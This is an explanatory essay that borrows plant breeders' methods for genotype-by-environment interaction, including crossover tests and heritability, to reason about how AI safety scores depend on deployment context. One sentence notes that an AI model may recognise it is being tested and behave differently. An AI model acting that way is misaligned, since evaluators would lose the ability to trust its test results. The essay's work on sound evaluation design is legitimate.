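# Genotype-by-environment interaction and the dependence of AI evaluations on deployment context

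## How crop varieties and AI models are tested before release

Genotype-by-environment interaction is the tendency of different genetic lines to respond differently to the same change in environment. One wheat variety might outyield another by a tonne per hectare on deep clay but by almost nothing on thin chalk. Plant breeders have worked on this problem for about a century because they have to recommend varieties for fields they have never planted. They grow the candidates at many sites over more than one year, then use statistics to estimate how much of each result comes from the variety, how much from the place and season, and how much from the particular combination of the two.

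Developers of AI models face a problem that looks similar. They run safety tests on a model before release, but people then use it in many situations the testers never tried. These models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can write, converse and operate other software. A model's deployment context is everything around it in use: the task, the language, the users, the tools, the system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's first message), and the scaffold (software around the model that adds steps such as calling tools or splitting up a task). A model may behave well in one deployment context and badly in another. How much AI developers can learn from plant breeders depends on how similar the two kinds of testing are.

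### Testing a crop variety

A breeding programme begins with far more candidate lines than it can afford to grow at every site, so early trials test many lines in few places. For maize, the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture (IITA, 2022) prescribes a first stage with many entries, two locations and two replications, a replication being one complete sowing of all the entries at a site. Excellence in Breeding (2022), a platform that supports crop-breeding programmes, describes late-stage trials as testing a relatively small number of advanced lines at multiple locations. By then the breeder wants to predict each line's true value in the target population of environments, meaning all the environments in which farmers will grow it, weighted by how common each is. An environment here is one site in one season, so a farm that hosts a trial for two years supplies two environments.

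The choice of sites therefore matters. GRDC, Australia's Grains Research and Development Corporation, spreads its national variety trials to represent all the growing environments. It puts fewer trials in large uniform regions and avoids clusters of sites with similar conditions, where another trial would add little. In Britain, new varieties go through official Variety List Trials, and *Great Britain and Northern Ireland Variety List Trials* (2026) gives the procedures for cereals. The winter wheat trials for the 2027 harvest have 17 sites, from Kent to Angus. All 17 have plots with a fungicide programme, and six also have plots without fungicide, so management varies as well as soil and weather.

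At each site the trial operator looks for uniform soil of a type that local farmers use for cereals, away from trees and hedges, on land that had no trial the year before. The operator then sows each variety in two to four separate plots. The harvested area of a treated plot must be at least 19 square metres if there are two replicates and 15 if there are more. Within a replicate, the plan may group the varieties into sub-blocks so that statisticians can compare plots on nearly the same soil. If an operator moves a plot out of its sub-block by mistake, they treat it as missing. Sowing density depends on the sowing date, and the guide for winter wheat is 200 plants per square metre in September, 250 in October and 300 in November. After harvest, the yields are corrected to 15% moisture so that differences in water content don't affect the comparison.

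The operator grows the candidates alongside check varieties (called controls in the British procedures), which are established varieties with a known record. Winter wheat has five: two for animal feed, two for bread and one for biscuits. The checks give every trial a common baseline, so a breeder can compare a candidate with a variety from an earlier year if both grew beside the same checks. British trials generally run for two years, since a single season may be unusual.

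Virginia Tech, in its advice to farmers, distinguishes unreplicated trials, which have one plot of each variety in a field, from replicated trials, which usually have three or more. With only one plot, a high yield could be due to either the variety or a good patch of soil. But replicates use land and labour that could have gone into more sites. FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, notes that trials on farmers' own land may have more locations and few or no replicates, to limit the number of plots per site. If several farmers in one locality each grow a single set of plots, the analyst can treat the farms as replicates of one local trial.

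Breeders average the plots of each variety in each environment to get a cell mean, and they work from the table of these means. A small table from the 1930s still serves as a teaching example for users of the statistical language R. According to R Documentation's *Yields from a Barley Field Trial*, agronomists grew five barley varieties at six locations in both 1931 and 1932, which gave sixty yields across twelve environments.

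### Testing an AI model for safety

A safety evaluation often begins with a fixed list of prompts. Some are requests that a safe model should refuse, such as help with breaking into a company's network. Others only sound alarming, and the model should answer them. The testers choose a system prompt and settings, then send each request to the model, usually several times, because its output is partly random and it may refuse on one run and comply on the next. A grader then marks the answers. The grader can be a person, a simple program that checks for a particular result, or a second AI model with written marking instructions. The score is a proportion, such as the share of answers that gave harmful help.

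Other evaluations use simulated tasks. Testers give the model a job in a mock workplace, with an email account and a folder of files, and include an opportunity for misconduct, such as a password the model has no permission to use. A grader reads the log of the model's actions and records whether it took the opportunity. These tasks are closer to how businesses use AI agents, but each takes longer to build and run, so there are usually fewer of them.

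Suppose testers send 400 requests ten times each, and the grader marks 60 of the 4,000 answers as harmful, a score of 1.5%. If the developer's previous model scored 3% on the same requests, the new one looks safer, and with so many answers the difference is unlikely to be luck. But all 4,000 answers may come from a single set-up, such as English questions asked one at a time with one system prompt and no tools. Testers often add a few more set-ups, such as other languages or longer conversations, but these are still few compared with the variety of uses after release. A single reported figure is in effect an average over whichever set-ups the testers happened to choose.

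### The additive model and its interaction term

Breeders describe the results of a trial as a sum:

**score = overall mean + variety effect + environment effect + interaction + error**

The main effect of a variety is how far its average across all environments lies above or below the overall mean. The main effect of an environment is how far its average across all varieties lies from the same mean. Interaction is the part of a cell mean that the two main effects do not account for, and error is the scatter among plots of the same variety in the same environment. Semahegn (2026), in *Genotype × Environment Interaction Analysis in Plant Breeding*, likewise defines interaction as a departure from the additive effects of genotype and environment.

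The table below has invented yields in tonnes per hectare, with the interaction in brackets.

| | Wet site | Middling site | Dry site | Variety mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variety A | 10.0 (+0.5) | 8.7 (+0.2) | 6.8 (−0.7) | 8.5 |
| Variety B | 8.9 (−0.1) | 7.8 (−0.2) | 7.3 (+0.3) | 8.0 |
| Variety C | 8.1 (−0.4) | 7.5 (0.0) | 6.9 (+0.4) | 7.5 |
| Site mean | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |

Variety A averages 8.5, which is 0.5 above the overall mean of 8.0. The dry site averages 7.0, which is 1.0 below the overall mean. If the two effects added up, A would yield 8.0 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 7.5 at the dry site. It yields 6.8, so the interaction is −0.7. A farmer there who chose by average yield would plant A and get the lowest yield of the three varieties.

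That −0.7 is credible only if it is large relative to the error, meaning the variation among plots of the same variety at the same site. Suppose A's three plots at the dry site yielded 6.5, 6.8 and 7.1 tonnes, and repeat plots elsewhere vary about as much. The standard error of a mean of three such plots is about 0.17. An interaction of −0.7 is hard to attribute to chance, but B's −0.1 at the wet site could easily be noise. With only one plot of each variety at each site, a breeder could not directly tell interaction from error.

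Interaction can be separated from error indirectly when there is only one record for each line in each environment. Morgante and Tiezzi (2025), in *When does accounting for gene–environment interactions improve complex trait prediction?*, did this for the lifespans of 176 inbred lines of fruit fly in six environments (both sexes at three temperatures), using measures of how similar the lines were genetically and how similar the environments were. Environment accounted for about 72% of the variation, genetic differences between lines for 12%, and interaction for 8%. (Breeders call these shares variance components.) A change of environment that lengthens or shortens every line's life equally does not affect which line lives longest. Only the genetic differences and the interaction affect that, and interaction made up two fifths of their combined 20%.

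The amount of interaction also depends on the scale of measurement, which is a problem for safety scores in particular. Suppose two AI models give harmful answers 1% and 2% of the time in plain conversation, and 10% and 20% of the time when they have tools. The gap between them grows from one percentage point to ten, which is a strong interaction on the additive scale. On a ratio scale there is no interaction, because the second model gives harmful answers twice as often as the first in both contexts. Both descriptions are correct, so an analyst has to choose a scale before saying how large the interaction is.

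The idea of genotype-by-environment interaction is older than the statistics used to analyse it. Peirson, in *Richard Woltereck's Concept of Reaktionsnorm*, traces it to a 1909 paper in which the zoologist Richard Woltereck raised genetically uniform lines of water flea on different levels of nutrients, plotted traits such as head height against the nutrient level, and got a different curve for each line. Woltereck called a genotype's full range of responses its *Reaktionsnorm*, or reaction norm. The statistical method came from Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. Parolini (2014), in *The Emergence of Modern Statistics in Agricultural Science*, describes the trial behind it, in which Thomas Eden planted twelve potato varieties under six manuring treatments in 1922, with three plots of each variety on the half of the field that had farmyard manure and three on the half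 that had none. Ronald Fisher, the station's first statistician, analysed the results with an assistant, Winifred Mackenzie. Fisher and Mackenzie (1923), in *Studies in crop variation. II. The manurial response of different potato varieties*, suspected that discrepancies between experiments were often ordinary field error, though many agriculturists assumed that varieties differ in their response to manure. According to Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments" by R.A. Fisher*, their paper has the first published analysis of variance table, with separate entries for varieties, manuring and the interaction of the two, and they also tried a multiplicative version of the model. Yates and Cochran (1938), in *The analysis of groups of experiments*, warned that the standard analysis may need changing when experiments are repeated at several places or in several years,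 because some experiments have larger errors than others and the interaction may not be uniform.

### Putting AI models in the place of varieties

In the AI version of the breeders' sum, the model replaces the variety, the deployment context replaces the environment, and a test item or repeated run replaces the plot. The score might be the share of answers that are harmful. This comparison still needs to be tested, and some parts of it fit better than others.

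An AI model corresponds quite well to a crop variety. Farmers in different counties can sow the same variety, just as businesses with different uses can run the same model. In both cases, testers need to be sure that it is the same variety or model. The British procedures invalidate a candidate's tests if more than 10% of the plants in a check of its seed are off type, and AI testers have a comparable worry when a developer updates a model between evaluation and release. A fungicide programme resembles the filters that a company puts around a model, because both are external protection that some users will go without. Testers could include an older model in every round to serve as a check variety, provided that its developer keeps it available and unchanged.

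The plot is harder to match to part of an AI evaluation. Repeated runs of one prompt are a fair match for replicate plots, since they differ only by chance. Different prompts are a worse match because one model may slip on questions about chemicals and another on questions about fraud. This is a small interaction between model and prompt, which an analyst who treats every prompt as another replicate plot will count as error.

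Speed criticizes Fisher's methods for concentrating on the error within a single experiment. In farming, that error is often far smaller than the variation between years and between locations, and Speed argues that it is the least important part of the variation for practical purposes. The same criticism applies to the 4,000 answers in the hypothetical evaluation above. Another 4,000 from the same set-up would reduce the error further, but testers need more contexts to measure the interaction.

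In Semahegn's review, breeders use machine learning to analyse trials and forecast how crop lines will perform in environments where nobody has grown them. Treating the AI model itself as the variety being tested is a further step, and the comparison could fail in two obvious places. First, GRDC can see from a map of the grain belt which conditions its sites have missed, but there is no agreed map of deployment contexts, and users keep inventing new ones after release. Second, being in an official trial doesn't change how a wheat plant grows, but an AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result.

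## Interaction and changes of rank

In the table of invented yields above, variety A yields 1.1 tonnes per hectare more than variety B at the wet site and 0.9 more at the middling site, but 0.5 less at the dry site. Variety B yields more than variety C at all three sites, by 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4 tonnes. Both pairs show interaction, because the gap between the varieties depends on the site, but only the first pair changes order. Breeders call an interaction that reverses the order of two varieties a crossover interaction, and one that changes only the size of the gap a non-crossover interaction.

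For two varieties and two environments, the interaction is the change in the gap:

**interaction = (A₁ − B₁) − (A₂ − B₂)**

Here A₁ is the cell mean of variety A in environment 1, and so on. A good season raises A₁ and B₁ alike, so the main effect of the environment cancels within each gap between the varieties. Subtracting one gap from the other cancels the main effects of the varieties, leaving the interaction plus some error. In a crossover, the two gaps have opposite signs.

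Malosetti, Ribaut and van Eeuwijk (2013), in *The statistical analysis of multi-environment data*, give the example of two lines that differ only in drought tolerance. The tolerant line yields more on dry land, and the difference disappears where there is enough water. This is a non-crossover interaction, and a breeder can recommend the tolerant line for both environments. In a crossover interaction, the lines change rank, so the best choice depends on the environment. According to *Genetic Dissection of Phosphorus Use Efficiency and Genotype-by-Environment Interaction in Maize*, breeders can test in a few representative environments if the ranking never changes, but have to judge their material in all the target environments if it does.

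### Interactions that depend on the scale

The earlier example of harmful answers showed an interaction on one scale and none on another. On a third scale, an interaction can change direction. Suppose AI model A passes 90% of safety tests in one deployment context and 75% in another, while model B passes 75% and 50%. The odds in the table are passes divided by failures.

| | Context 1 | Context 2 |
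| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90% (odds 9) | 75% (odds 3) |
| Model B | 75% (odds 3) | 50% (odds 1) |
| Gap in percentage points | 15 | 25 |
| A's odds divided by B's | 3 | 3 |
| B's failure rate divided by A's | 2.5 | 2 |

The difference between the models is larger in context 2 when measured in percentage points, the same in both contexts when measured as an odds ratio, and larger in context 1 when measured as a ratio of failure rates.

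Psychologists have the same problem with memory experiments. They use the chance of a correct answer to measure the quality of the information in memory, but they seldom know the curve that relates the two. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment that tests recall after 5 and 20 seconds under two conditions, where the chance of a correct answer falls further in one condition than in the other. Loftus drew four plausible curves. With two of them, forgetting was faster in that condition, with another it was equally fast in both, and with the last it was slower. If psychologists know just that better information gives more correct answers, they can draw a firm conclusion about an interaction in memory itself only from a crossover.

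Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate this with a drive of 100 km. Driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60. They also questioned students and faculty, checked textbooks and reviewed a year of articles from one journal, and concluded that experimental psychologists were generally unaware of the issue 33 years after Loftus wrote about it.

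A pass rate is likewise an indirect measure of how strongly a model tends to behave safely, and nobody knows the curve relating the two either. Pass rates near 100% can differ only slightly, so an easy context can make two very different models look alike.

Rescaling that preserves order cannot remove a crossover between two models in two contexts. Suppose A's pass rate is 95% in the first context and 80% in the second, while B's is 90% and 88%. Any such rescaling keeps 95 above 90 and 88 above 80, so A still leads in the first context and B in the second. A's score minus B's is therefore positive in the first context and negative in the second, so the two gaps cannot be equal.

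The converse does not quite hold, because some interactions survive every rescaling although no variety changes rank. One case is a pair of contexts that affect two models in opposite directions. If A goes from 90% to 95% while B goes from 80% to 70%, A leads throughout, but the gap grows on any scale. Another case needs at least three varieties and three environments. This is one of Loftus's examples, with the numbers as percentages:

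| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variety R | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Variety Q | 45 | 50 | 65 |
| Variety P | 10 | 35 | 55 |

The varieties rank in the same order in every environment, and the environments rank in the same order for every variety. Even so, no order-preserving rescaling can turn every cell into the sum of a variety value (R, Q or P) and an environment value (e₁, e₂ or e₃). If one did, R + e₂ would exceed Q + e₃ because 70 is above 65, and Q + e₁ would exceed P + e₂ because 45 is above 35. Adding these inequalities and cancelling Q and e₂ gives R + e₁ > P + e₃. But R scores 50 in environment 1 and P scores 55 in environment 3, so R + e₁ would also have to be less than P + e₃, which is a contradiction.

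Rescaling may be the wrong choice even where it would remove an interaction. *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) discusses a Swedish study of lung cancer. Compared with people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, smokers had 21.7 times the risk, people exposed to asbestos had 10.2 times, and people exposed to both had 43.1 times. If the risks multiplied, the last figure would be about 221, and if they added it would be 30.9. The data were consistent with adding. For a health service deciding whether to make a special effort to stop asbestos workers smoking, the additive scale is the useful one because it counts cases, and on that scale the data gave no reason for a special effort. The additive scale is also the useful one for a company with a million conversations in each of the two contexts in the first table. If the tests are representative, choosing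 A over B prevents 150,000 failures in one context and 250,000 in the other, regardless of how the odds compare.

### Reversals that come from chance

All of this assumes that the cell means are exact. In practice they contain error, and error alone can reverse an order. Suppose model A truly passes 94% of tests and model B 93%, in both of two contexts, so there is no interaction on any scale. Testers give each model 500 items in each context. The standard error of a gap is then about 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than the true gap of one point. A comes out ahead in a given context about 74% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. The two contexts therefore disagree about which model is better with probability 2 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 39%. (Without counting ties, strict reversals occur about 34% of the time.)

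With five contexts instead of two, the chance that at least one disagrees with the others rises to 78%. With ten times as many items, two contexts would disagree only about 4% of the time. These figures assume that the two models' results are independent. If both models answer the same items and tend to fail on the same ones, the gap between their scores is less noisy and reversals are rarer.

So a change of rank in a table of averages is weak evidence of a crossover, although some crop researchers treat it as sufficient, as in *A comparison of statistical methods for assessing winter wheat grain yield stability*. A sorghum trial in India shows how hard it can be to tell whether a crossover is real. *Development of Sorghum Genotypes for Improved Yield and Resistance to Grain Mold* (Aruna, Das and colleagues, 2021) compared 35 lines at four locations. The yield ranking at Parbhani ran partly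 opposite to the one at Hyderabad, with a rank correlation of −0.38, and the analysis put Parbhani in a group of its own with its own best line. But at Parbhani only 13% of the variation among line averages reflected real differences between lines, against 80% or more at each of the other locations. Pure noise would tend to give a correlation near zero, and −0.38 passes the usual test of significance, so the two rankings may really differ to some extent, but the choice of best line at Parbhani is still close to a guess.

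Following such guesses reduces yield. FAO reports unpublished results in which analysts recommended two varieties for each location and then checked them against independent data. Varieties chosen with a statistical model that filtered out some of the noise yielded 4 to 5% more than those chosen because they were the observed winners at each site.

### Tests for a change of rank

An ordinary test for interaction checks whether the gaps differ, which they can do without any change of order. In 1984 Azzalini and Cox published a test for reversals. Moro and Denis (1997), in *Selecting genotypes by clustering, for qualitative genotype by environment interaction*, describe how it works for two varieties in two environments. The analyst divides each gap by its standard error. The reversal counts only if the gaps have opposite signs and both ratios exceed a critical value in size, which depends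 on the accepted false-alarm rate. Moro and Denis applied the test to 41 varieties at seven locations, sorting them into groups, each headed by its best variety. None of the 52 apparent reversals between a group's best variety and another member in the final grouping was significant.

Gail and Simon devised a test in 1985 for medical trials, to check whether a treatment helps some groups of patients and harms others. It can handle any number of groups. The analyst divides the difference between treatments in each group by its standard error and squares the result, then adds up the squares separately for the groups that favour each treatment. Both sums must exceed a critical value for the test to detect a reversal. Baker applied the test to crop trials in 1988, with a stricter significance level to allow for the number of comparisons. The correction matters because even ten varieties in eight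 environments give 1,260 combinations of two varieties and two environments in which a reversal could appear. The test also suits pass rates, since it can be computed from differences between proportions, as the statistical package SAS does (*The FREQ Procedure*).

For two contexts and a 5% false-alarm rate, the critical value is 2.71. In the earlier crossover, A scores 95% and 80% and B scores 90% and 88%. With 500 items per model in each context, the squares are about 9.1 in A's favour and 12.0 in B's, so the reversal is significant. With the same percentages from 100 items, the squares would be 1.8 and 2.4, and testers could not rule out chance.

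These tests rarely give false alarms but often miss real crossovers. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, simulated trials with 200 patients and six patterns of crossover. The Gail–Simon test detected the crossover in 4% to 76% of trials, depending on the pattern, and in 16% or fewer for four of the six patterns. The ordinary test for interaction detected an interaction in at least 77% of trials for every pattern. The Gail–Simon test often misses crossovers because evidence for the rarer direction of effect comes only from the few groups in which it occurs. Boos and colleagues give the example of a ten-centre trial large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a treatment's average effect. If the treatment does harm in two centres, equal in size to its average benefit, the Gail–Simon test has at most a 35% chance of detecting the crossover.

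Boos and colleagues regard the main danger as being that a researcher who gets a non-significant result may conclude that the variation doesn't matter. They suggest estimating the size of the interaction instead, by dividing the standard deviation of the true gaps by the average gap. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the order is reversed in about 2% of groups when this ratio is 0.5, and in about 16% when it is 1. Suppose one AI model beats another by four percentage points on average, and the gap varies between contexts with a standard deviation of four points after subtracting sampling error. The other model should then be better in roughly one context in six, even if no single reversal is significant.

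### Rank changes among ten barley lines

*Genotype by Environment Interaction for Agro‐Morphological Traits and Grain Yield Stability* (Mengiste, Worku and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of ten barley lines on acid soils in two districts of southern Ethiopia, Hulla and Gumer. The trial ran in 2021 and 2022, with and without lime, which gave eight environments. Each line had three plots in each environment. The table shows the yields of four lines in four of the environments, in tonnes per hectare.

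| | Hulla 2021, no lime | Hulla 2022, no lime | Gumer 2022, no lime | Gumer 2022, limed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G9 | 3.41 | 1.99 | 3.52 | 4.53 |
| G1 | 3.42 | 1.92 | 3.13 | 3.87 |
| G7 | 2.47 | 1.55 | 2.94 | 3.55 |
| G5 | 2.95 | 0.96 | 1.93 | 2.96 |
| Mean of all ten lines | 2.76 | 1.43 | 2.56 | 3.47 |

G5 yielded 0.48 tonnes more than G7 in Hulla in 2021 and 1.01 tonnes less in Gumer in 2022. Given the error among plots at each site, those gaps are about five and eight standard errors, too large to be chance even allowing for the pair having been chosen from 45. Their order also reversed within Hulla between the two years. G1 and G9 change places too, but G1's lead in Hulla in 2021 was only 0.01 tonnes, about a tenth of a standard error, so that change is not evidence of a real reversal. Interaction made up only 7% of the variation among the cell means in the full table, so a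 small share can still include a large change of rank.

The G5–G7 crossover doesn't affect what farmers should plant, because other lines beat both. FAO advises that only crossovers between the best-ranking entries matter for recommending varieties. By that standard this trial is simple, because G9 had the highest yield in five of the eight environments and came within 0.17 tonnes of the highest in the other three.

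### Choosing the best and meeting a threshold

Breeders pay most attention to crossovers because their job is to choose among candidates. As with the lifespans of the fruit flies, a change that affects every candidate equally does not change their ranking, and Malosetti and colleagues say that differences between environments are not a major concern for breeders. Bančič, Gorjanc and Tolhurst (2024) likewise note in *A framework for simulating genotype-by-environment interaction using multiplicative models* that changes of rank complicate selection more than changes of scale do. A business that has decided to use an AI model and is comparing three is in much the same position.

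A change in deployment context can push models below a safety threshold without changing their ranking. Suppose a developer requires a pass rate of at least 90%, and three models score 97%, 95% and 93% in plain conversation. With access to tools, all three drop by ten points, to 87%, 85% and 83%. There is no interaction in percentage points and the ranking is unchanged, but every model now fails the requirement, which an analysis that looked only for crossovers would miss.

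In the barley trial, none of the ten lines grown on unlimed soil in Hulla in 2022 reached the overall mean of 2.79 tonnes. Even G9 yielded only 1.99. A farmer who needed 2.5 tonnes to cover costs could not have got it by choosing a better line. On limed soil in the same district and year, the ten lines averaged 2.63 tonnes, compared with 1.43 without lime. If a context makes every AI model less safe, the remedy may likewise be to change the context, for example by adding filters or removing a tool.

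Non-crossover interactions can also cause a breach. If one model's pass rate goes from 97% to 95% when it gets tools and another's goes from 95% to 85%, the order holds but the second model falls below a 90% threshold. A crossover can be harmless, since two models that swap scores of 99.5% and 99.2% between contexts both meet the threshold in both. The choice of scale does not affect which models meet it, because a pass rate of at least 90% is the same requirement as odds of at least nine to one. But a tester needs each model's pass rate in each context, which neither a ranking nor an average over contexts provides.

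## How reliable a ranking from several environments is

A trial covers only a few of the environments in which farmers will grow a variety. If breeders repeated it at other sites, the ranking would change somewhat, even with enough plots to make error negligible. The size of the change depends on three variance components: V(G) for the varieties' main effects, V(GE) for their interaction with the environment and V(error) for the scatter among plots.

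### Heritability of a variety mean

Suppose breeders grow each variety in e environments, with r plots in each, and average all its plots. In the additive model this average is the overall mean plus the variety effect, the average of e environment effects, the average of e interactions and the average of e × r errors. The environment effects cancel when breeders compare varieties, and averaging n independent quantities divides their variance by n. The variance among the variety averages is therefore V(G) + V(GE)/e + V(error)/(er), and only the V(G) part would persist in new environments. Its share is the heritability of a variety mean:

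**heritability = V(G) / [V(G) + V(GE)/e + V(error)/(er)]**

This is also the expected correlation between the averages from one trial and those from another of the same size in different environments. The name is a little loose because the ratio is closer to repeatability than to heritability when breeders estimate it without genetic markers, as *Understanding the Effectiveness of Genomic Prediction in Tetraploid Potato* points out. A tester of AI models needs only repeatability.

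Take V(G) = 4, V(GE) = 6 and V(error) = 20, and suppose the breeder can afford 24 plots of each variety.

| Sites | Plots per site | Heritability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.72 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.79 |

The heritability is 4 / (4 + 6 + 0.83) with one site and 4 / (4 + 0.75 + 0.83) with eight. The error term is 20/24 = 0.83 in every row, so all the improvement comes from averaging the interaction over more sites. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the one-site trial puts two randomly chosen varieties in the right order 71% of the time, and the eight-site trial does so 82% of the time.

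More plots at a single site can reduce only the 0.83 term, so heritability there cannot exceed 4/10, or 0.40. Five plots, one at each of five sites, give 0.43.

A breeder with only one site might not notice the problem. The true differences between varieties at that site have a variance of V(G) + V(GE) = 10, and the breeder can't separate the two parts using that site's data. The trial's heritability would appear to be 10/10.83, or 0.92. Yan (2021), in *A Systematic Narration of Some Key Concepts and Procedures in Plant Breeding*, accepts single-trial heritability as a check on data quality but not as a basis for final selection. The percentages given earlier for the sorghum trial's separate locations are single-trial heritabilities.

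In the table, one plot at each of 24 sites does best, but a new site usually costs much more than another plot at an existing one. Breeders also need some replicates to estimate error, so they often replicate only some entries at each site and apply the error estimate to all of them. In the Australian wheat trials covered by *Prediction of Australian wheat genotype by environment interactions and mega-environments*, the median trial had about 70% of its entries in single plots and 28% in two.

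### Component sizes in official trials

Breeders with several years of data can split the interaction into three parts. Variety-by-site interaction recurs at the same site every year. Variety-by-year interaction affects all sites in one season. Variety-by-site-by-year interaction is peculiar to one site in one season. With s sites, y years and r plots in each trial, Yan gives the denominator of the heritability as:

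**V(G) + V(G × site)/s + V(G × year)/y + V(G × site × year)/(sy) + V(error)/(rsy)**

Official German trials provide some of the best estimates. *Genetic and Environmental Variability of Yields in the Official FRG Variety Performance* (Utz and Laidig, 1989) analysed West German trials of 16 crops and averaged the ratios for six cereals. *Effects of systematic data reduction on trend estimation from German registration trials* (Hartung, Laidig and Piepho, 2023) used 1,622 winter wheat trials from 1983 to 2016. The table gives each component as a multiple of V(G).

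| | Six cereals (Utz and Laidig) | Winter wheat (Hartung and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variety × site | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Variety × year | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Variety × site × year | 1.4 | 0.72 |
| Error | 2.5 (one plot) | 0.71 (average of one trial) |

In both datasets, the three interactions together are larger than the lasting differences between varieties, and most of the interaction is specific to one site in one season. Breeders can't predict that part from knowing the site, so they have to average it out.

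Utz and Laidig noted that 1,000 plots at one site in one year are only about as precise as one plot at each of two sites. Their variance ratio for cereals gives a heritability of 0.32 for the 1,000 plots, 0.29 for the two plots, and 0.36 if a third site is added. Testing in a single year limits heritability to 1/1.4, or 0.71, even with unlimited sites. The old official design used 12 sites, three years and six plots per trial, or 216 plots per variety. Its heritability averaged 0.86 across crops but was only 0.64 for spring wheat.

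Officials and breeders often have to act on less data. In the wheat trials analyzed by Hartung and colleagues, a candidate's first year covered about 11 locations, which gives a heritability of roughly 0.73 for yield, based on their variance components. More than half of the candidates dropped out after that year, though quality and disease resistance also influenced the decision.

These ratios depend on the trait and on which varieties are in the trial. Laidig, Piepho and colleagues (2016), in *Breeding progress, environmental variation and correlation of winter wheat yield and quality*, found that environment strongly influenced grain yield, while differences between varieties accounted for more than 60% of the variation in loaf volume and several other baking traits. Yan uses oat trials in Quebec to show how much the choice of varieties matters. A heritability of 0.75 requires V(G × year)/y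 to be no more than a third of V(G), even with unlimited sites and plots. Meeting that requirement would have taken little more than one year for the varieties tested from 2013 to 2015, but more than six years for those tested from 2016 to 2018, which differed less from one another.

### Relative and absolute error

Educational testers arrived at the same algebra. A pupil's essay mark depends partly on the pupil, partly on the question and partly on the examiner, and some examiners are kinder to some pupils than to others. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). The pupil takes the place of the variety, and questions and examiners take the place of sites and years. The generalizability coefficient is V(pupil) divided by the sum of V(pupil) and the interaction and error terms, where each interaction or error term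 is first divided by the number of conditions the tester averages over. With environments as the only condition, the coefficient is the heritability of a variety mean.

The theory separates relative error from absolute error. Relative error consists of residual error and the interactions between the conditions and the thing being measured, because only these can change a ranking. Absolute error also includes the main effects of the conditions. For example, an examiner who takes five marks off everyone does not change the ranking but may fail pupils who deserved to pass.

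The absolute error can be much larger than the relative error. In the winter wheat data, sites, years and their combinations accounted for about 81% of the variation, and varieties for only 7%. For a trial at 12 locations in one year, these variance components give a standard error of about 0.22 tonnes per hectare for a variety's standing relative to the others, but 0.64 tonnes per hectare for its long-run yield. Testers who want to know whether an AI model meets a safety threshold likewise have to use the absolute error.

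Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates how to divide a testing budget, using simulated marks that three AI models, acting as examiners, gave to 120 written requests by learners of English. When one model marked the same requests repeatedly with the same instructions, its marks agreed closely, with a coefficient of about 0.93. The coefficient for a single mark was 0.74 when differences between models and between wordings of the instructions counted as error. Five repeated runs raised it to 0.78. Four marks, one for each pairing of two models with two wordings, raised it to 0.88.

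Kishore also notes that the right coefficient depends on how widely the tester wants to generalize. If the three models are the only examiners anyone will ever use, their disagreements are part of the result rather than error. Likewise, a company that will use an AI model only in the four contexts it has tested doesn't need to treat differences between them as a sampling problem, though a developer releasing a model to the public does.

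### AI benchmarks as trials

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applied generalizability theory to benchmarks on which one AI model grades other models' answers. The main design had 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each), nine graders and three gradings of every answer on a scale from 0 to 5. A grader is comparable to a site because some graders favour some systems. With one grader, the coefficient approaches V(system) / [V(system) + V(system × grader)] as the number of questions grows. This limit has the same form as 4/10 in the crop example.

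On open-ended questions from the widely used MT-Bench set, this ceiling was 0.60, but Anand's graders included a deliberately weak one, an outdated one and a duplicate. With only the six current graders, the ceiling was 0.798, just short of the conventional target of 0.8, and it took five graders to reach the target with 30 questions. On three other sets of questions, the ceiling for the six was between 0.83 and 0.93, so a single grader could be enough to reach the target.

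The ceiling also depended on the grading format. It rose to 0.986 when graders chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, although that test had only 11 systems. In this format, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Testers can correct for that bias by showing every pair in both orders.

The prompt configurations are more relevant to this comparison, because a prompt is part of the deployment context. On MT-Bench, 56% of the variation between systems was between configurations of the same model. When Anand ranked models rather than combinations of model and prompt, the ceiling with nine graders fell from 0.60 to 0.40.

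More test items cannot replace more contexts, because they don't reduce V(GE)/e. The 2026 benchmark *STRABLE* gives an idea of how much adding contexts helps. It compared 445 machine-learning pipelines, using 108 real data tables containing text and numbers as the contexts. Rankings from two separate sets of 54 tables disagreed on about 7% of pairs of pipelines. By extrapolation, the ranking from all 108 tables would disagree with the ranking from unlimited tables of the same kinds on about 3.5% of pairs.

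That ideal ranking is still an average over one mixture of tables. About 45% of pairs changed order between the third of tables with the shortest text entries and the third with the longest, close to the 50% expected if the two rankings were unrelated. Heritability likewise applies only to the population of environments from which the breeder drew the sites.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, treated six benchmarks as environments and analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. They classified each model by architecture, contributor (the person or organisation that submitted it) and type, such as chat-tuned or merged from other models. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. The three model characteristics and their combinations accounted for about 27%, and their interactions with the benchmarks for about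 15%. The remaining 15% mixes noise with differences that these characteristics don't capture. Many combinations occurred rarely or never, so the estimated shares for the more complex interactions are rough.

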